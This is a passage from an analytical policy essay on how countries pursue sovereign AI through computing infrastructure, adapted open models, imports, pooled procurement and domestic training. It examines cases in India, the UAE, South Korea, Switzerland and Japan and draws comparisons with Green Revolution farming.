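The choice of analogy can also determine the conclusion. *Sovereign AI* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which began under state control and grew into networks that no single state controlled. That comparison makes shared systems look natural, while a comparison with oil would do the same for nationalisation. The histories of oil and farming both suggest that a country needs people who can develop a technology as well as operate it. But researchers chose these two cases for their resemblance to AI, not at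 random, and nobody has counted the countries that bought a foreign technology, never learned to make it and still did well.

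## Which of these policies are countries applying to AI, and what control do they gain?

Most governments that want more control over AI are buying computing power, which resembles India's investment in costly fertiliser plants more than its cheap and successful wheat breeding. Fewer are developing models that their own institutions can alter and keep.

### What the CNAS index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tracks sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 of them in 67 countries and the European Union, up from one in January 2023.

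Infrastructure, such as data centres and programmes that lend computing time to researchers, made up 80 per cent of the new projects in the first half of 2026. Data projects, which gather material for training models, made up 5 per cent. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts the shares across the whole index at 59 per cent infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data. If training data are the nearest equivalent of germplasm, the material plant breeders work from, governments are neglecting it in favour of the equivalent of farm machinery. The count may exaggerate this neglect, because a team that trains a national model usually gathers data too.

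About 63 of the projects involve models, and 25 of these build on a named existing model. Fourteen of the 25 use Meta's Llama, and three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Singapore, Egypt and Kazakhstan. Another 21 projects train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS puts their share at about 40 per cent of model projects, although 21 out of 63 is only a third. All of these models are far behind the leading models, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

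American companies are involved in about half of the infrastructure and model projects, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The true shares may be higher, since some projects don't disclose their suppliers.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects that have government support, a stated national purpose and a substantial contribution. Where the budget is public, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. Contracts that mainly buy access to a commercial model don't count. A country whose ministries all rely on one American API could therefore appear in the index only for a small language model that few of them use.

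The index also gives every project the same weight. A $4.2 million computing centre at the University of Cape Town counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud. Adding up budgets doesn't solve this, because the published totals mix planned and actual spending. According to the index, Abu Dhabi's cloud has just over 4,000 Nvidia chips. That would be almost $900,000 a chip, so the budget probably covers much else.

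Some of the index's recent growth comes from better searching. The consensusdrift post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors, reports that the first edition listed 139 projects in April 2026. The total has since risen by 45, but governments started only 41 projects in the first half of 2026, so at least four of the additions must have started before 2026.

If a supplier raised its price or left, a country's options would depend on whether its institutions could adapt a model, keep running it, replace it or refuse it. A list of projects can't show whether they have these abilities.

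### India and the United Arab Emirates

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about 100 billion rupees ($1.1 billion). By early 2026 the mission had 38,000 AI chips, all from American firms, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026).

The mission also supports Sarvam, an Indian company that develops models for the country's 22 official languages. Rural patients use its technology over WhatsApp to get medical advice and book appointments. If a model handles a dialect poorly, Sarvam can retrain it without asking a foreign developer, much as Indian breeders selected amber-grained wheat for chapatis. Joshi describes where people use Sarvam's technology but not how accurate it is, so it's unclear whether these patients get better advice than a foreign model would give them.

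The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, about 130 times the IndiaAI budget. Emirati institutions have released several open-weight models, including Falcon and the Arabic-language Jais.

The Emirates at first used both American and Chinese technology. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to the country because of its ties to Chinese firms. The Emirates then cut back its use of Chinese technology and brought its security standards closer to America's. This resembles Johnson's use of wheat more closely than the Anthropic shutdown does, because another government changed its policy after Washington restricted a supply it needed. The Emirates has secured more reliable access to advanced technology by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms, but it still has no comparable source of chips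 elsewhere.

In February 2026 India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed that G42, an Emirati technology group, would build a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. The UAE will pay for it, and the data will stay in India under Indian rules. India will get some protection against problems at Nvidia, but Cerebras is also subject to American export orders.

### South Korea's moving target

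South Korea set itself a much harder task in June 2025, when it launched a competition to build a national model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

SK Telecom, a domestic company, trained an early entry, A.X K1, from scratch, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips that it bought itself for about 73 days. The model has 519 billion parameters, and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The government also lends chips to the competing teams, and planned to increase the number from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second.

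By August four teams had newer models that all scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47. The science ministry said this score ranked tenth in the world and was the highest for any country outside the United States and China.

The government eliminated Motif anyway, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Test scores counted for up to 40 of the 100 points, expert ratings for up to 35 and user ratings for up to 25, and officials judged Motif's model less usable than the others. This was a strange result for a project meant to match the world's best models, though South Korea has some reason to listen to users, because its Tongil rice had high yields but was unpopular.

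Meanwhile the leading models kept improving. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". By October he aimed to get closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, a lower target than the original. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government also planned to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate programme for frontier models from March 2027. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both programmes. If the new one succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use its model instead.

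Even so, the competition has left South Korea with several teams that can train a large model, so the country could replace a foreign model for much ordinary work. These teams depend on Nvidia chips, though one of them, Upstage, is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. American chip companies in turn depend partly on Korean memory chips.

### A Swiss translator and Japanese robots

Swiss public institutions trained a model called Apertus from scratch, using Nvidia chips in a Swiss supercomputer, and released it in 2025. Apertus is well behind the leading models. But the canton of Ticino, where most people speak Italian, fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model was better than Meta's Llama Scout.

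CNAS doesn't say whether anyone had fine-tuned Scout for the same job. If nobody had, the comparison may show the value of fine-tuning more than the quality of Apertus. Ticino does gain a model it can run on its own machines, which matters for documents it doesn't want to send abroad. Older models also remain good at translation. Meta's licence terms for Llama 4 would have barred a company across the border in Italy from building on Scout.

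Japan is attempting a larger project through Noetra, a company that a government agency selected to build models for robots, factories, transport and health care. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra. Its first major model is due around the 2028 fiscal year and a robotics model around 2030, so nobody can yet judge their performance.

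Japan's advantage is the data from its factories. Competing companies could improve a shared model without handing over their records if each trained it on its own site and sent back only the changes to the model. But the planned data centre will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, an unsigned online tracker, puts Japan's 2026 budget for domestic models and computing at 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion). This national figure doesn't show how much Noetra will receive.

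The table gives a rough judgement of what each country can do. During an embargo, every country listed could keep using the chips it already owns, but none could easily replace them.

| Country | Adapt a model | Keep running it | Replace a foreign model | Refuse a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, for Indian languages | Yes, on chips it already has | For some public services | Some model suppliers, but not American chip makers |
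| South Korea | Yes | Yes | For much ordinary work | Most model suppliers, at some loss of quality |
| Switzerland | Yes, as in Ticino | Yes | For translation and similar work | Foreign translation services |
| Japan (Noetra) | Planned | Planned | No model before about 2028 | No new ability yet |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, especially for Arabic | Its own models, though the American company Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's cloud | For some work | Gave up much Chinese technology under American pressure |

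### Buying a "sovereign" service

A government with no research team can buy a service that the seller describes as sovereign. In July 2026, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues at Stanford University examined such services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They found that these services can give a country more control over its data and machines, but often only change the form of its dependence on the American companies, and sometimes deepen it.

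The three kinds of cloud service they describe show where the control stops.

| Service | Who operates it | What the customer gains | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Local data processing, and sometimes encryption keys the company doesn't hold | The company must still obey American law |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS in France | A local company | Better legal protection against foreign demands for data | S3NS runs on Google's technology |
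| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Service can continue if the outside connection fails | American technology, and doubts about how disconnected some systems are |

Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court if anyone orders them to suspend their European services. The promise benefits customers, but the companies would not need to make it if such an order were impossible.

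A partner-run cloud resembles Nuziveedu's cotton, which depended on a licence for Monsanto's genes.

Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, and Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. Some developers there are getting access to advanced chips for the first time. A customer that later switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite much of its software. OpenAI had 18 partnerships in its programme for countries, and some would let governments run its models in local data centres. The governments can customise those models but can't inspect them or change how they work underneath. OpenAI also decided on its own to shelve a large data centre project in Britain.

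The Stanford researchers looked only at the main offers of a few dominant companies, so their findings may not apply to every contract. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the researchers consults for Google. These ties would more likely soften criticism of the companies than produce it.

Most of the smaller non-American companies reviewed also built on foreign chips, clouds or models, so buying from a domestic company often means depending indirectly on an American one.

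### The case for importing the best models

*Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, describes two camps in Britain. One thinks the country can't compete and should negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely on other countries as well as the United States, and to build technology that others need in return.

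Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes a detailed case for negotiated access for middle powers, countries with substantial economies but no AI industry to match America's or China's. Their companies will compete with foreign firms that use better models, and attackers may use better models against them. If small differences in ability decide these contests, a decent domestic model will not be enough. Yet middle powers lack the money and computing power to build the best models, and the data centres due to open this year are far larger than those behind America's present lead.

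Leicht therefore wants governments to sign long-term agreements with leading developers that also set terms for private customers. He separates three risks because each needs a different remedy. A supplier might raise prices, which a government can limit by making sure its services can switch models. It might ration computing power and serve its home market first, so the customer should use data centres run by several companies in several countries. It might also cut off access completely, and for that case he suggests secure domestic systems for the most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model, which allies could support together.

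This plan is weak because a developer can't promise what its government will allow. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company was obeying an order. A middle power would also need a commitment from Washington. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, experts at a workshop that month doubted the United States was a credible long-term partner. They thought a bargain was more likely to work for countries that have something the United States wants, such as Brazil's energy or India's data. Even those countries might be able to use a threat only once, because the AI supplier would then look for alternatives.

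Johnson preferred short wheat agreements with India because they gave him more influence, and a later president might feel the same about AI.

Leicht recognises that Washington may use technology deals to gain other concessions, and he says middle powers need more leverage. He still prefers imports, partly because he thinks a national model can take a long time to fail. A government that has spent a few hundred million on one will be tempted to wait another year before giving up on it, and may force its own offices to use an inferior product.

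### Adapting open models and using several suppliers

A country that can't train a leading model can adapt an open one. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, and the country can keep the adapted version, as India kept the varieties it selected from Mexican wheat.

Countries that rely on open models have no promise that developers will keep releasing new ones. Leicht argues that developers may stop, and that open models are usually a generation behind. American companies struggle to earn money from a capable model they give away, and China might share less once other countries depend on it. Being a generation behind matters much less for translation, though, than for defending a bank against attackers.

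Many governments have not yet worked out which jobs need the best model and which need only a good enough one, a question Stanford FSI considers crucial to their plans. A country could adapt open models for the easier work and import only what it needs for the rest. This would make the import agreement smaller and a cut-off less damaging.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends, among other approaches, using AI from several countries. For a country that relies on American companies, the only real alternatives are often Chinese or open models.

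That choice can cause political problems, as it did for the Emirates. The United States may also make it harder for other countries. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on technology supply chains. Under the draft, countries could not combine the agreement with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is evidence of an idea in Washington rather than a settled policy.

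### Buying together

IPPR doubts that Britain alone could control an essential part of the AI supply chain. It recommends managing dependence on American models by working with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also recommends that Britain encourage such cooperation.

Brookings sets out how public purchasing might work as an AI policy. Public authorities in the European Union buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year. Redirecting 1 per cent of that would be worth 20 billion euros a year, while the EU and its members have offered up to 10 billion euros of public money for as many as seven large AI data centres. The real potential is smaller, because much of the 2 trillion pays for things AI can't supply.

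Under the proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications and robotics, and let one another's companies compete for it. A company with a guaranteed order can borrow against it and begin work before the market is large. The governments would also share the most expensive facilities, and each would still decide how to use the resulting models. A first project could build on Noetra.

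Europe has tried this kind of cooperation before, with mixed results. Airbus became a successful aircraft maker with its own capital, a product to deliver and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for shared European cloud and data services, had little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product. It spent years on standards and produced no rival to the American cloud providers.

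The most likely reason for failure is that each country would want the data centre, the jobs and the leading company for itself. European governments already compete over these. Trade rules limit how far they can favour one another's firms, and Washington might respond by attaching conditions to chip exports. Brookings also estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public funds could supply only tens of billions. Guaranteed orders would attract some private money, but it might not cover the difference.

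The plan also faces more competition than Brazil's soybean breeders did. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore suggests concentrating on places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where a buyer may reject a Chinese system even if it is cheaper.

### Training at home

A country that trains its own model learns how to make the next one. The model also weakens a foreign supplier's threats, even if most people prefer the foreign product.

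South Korea provides evidence for and against this strategy. Its best team ranked tenth in the world, which is better than one would expect from Leicht's argument. But the government had to lower its target within about sixteen months. The new frontier programme's $3.5 billion is about 0.5% of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since the companies' spending also pays for machines that serve customers, but South Korea would still need to be far more efficient to catch up.

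A government could reduce this problem by choosing a task that foreign developers neglect, as Sarvam does with Indian languages. It would then judge its model by whether it helped rural patients, a more achievable goal than reaching 95 per cent of whatever the leading models can do next year. But foreign models are improving at neglected languages too, so this advantage could disappear.

### Farm precedents and the missing public breeder

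Each strategy has a partial precedent in farming.

| AI strategy | Nearest farm precedent | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access to American models | India's food aid agreements of the 1960s | Any way to stockpile a model's future answers, as India later stored grain |
| Adapting open weights | Indian selection from Mexican wheat | A public supplier that keeps sending better material |
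| Several suppliers | India's search for new fertiliser sellers in 2026 | Enough independent makers of advanced chips |
| Pooled procurement | Mexico's maize breeding consortium, which shared research but not purchases | A tested example in either field |
| Domestic training | Chinese short rice and Brazilian tropical soybeans | A stable target, such as a local soil or climate |

For small countries, the most serious difference from the Green Revolution is that AI has no obvious public supplier comparable to IRRI and CIMMYT, with similar funding and a duty to serve every country. Apertus is an open public model, but its developers are Swiss institutions. OpenEuroLLM, a shared programme to develop open models, is European.

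A public AI developer would struggle to release new leading models as often as its commercial rivals do. It would do better to supply smaller models for public services, along with data and tests that any country could use, than to compete at the frontier. Judging by Ticino's translation model, there would probably be some demand.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund should back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth to build a capability that none of their governments could afford alone. Poorer countries would benefit most if the group released its models to everyone, but its members might prefer to keep them for those who had paid.
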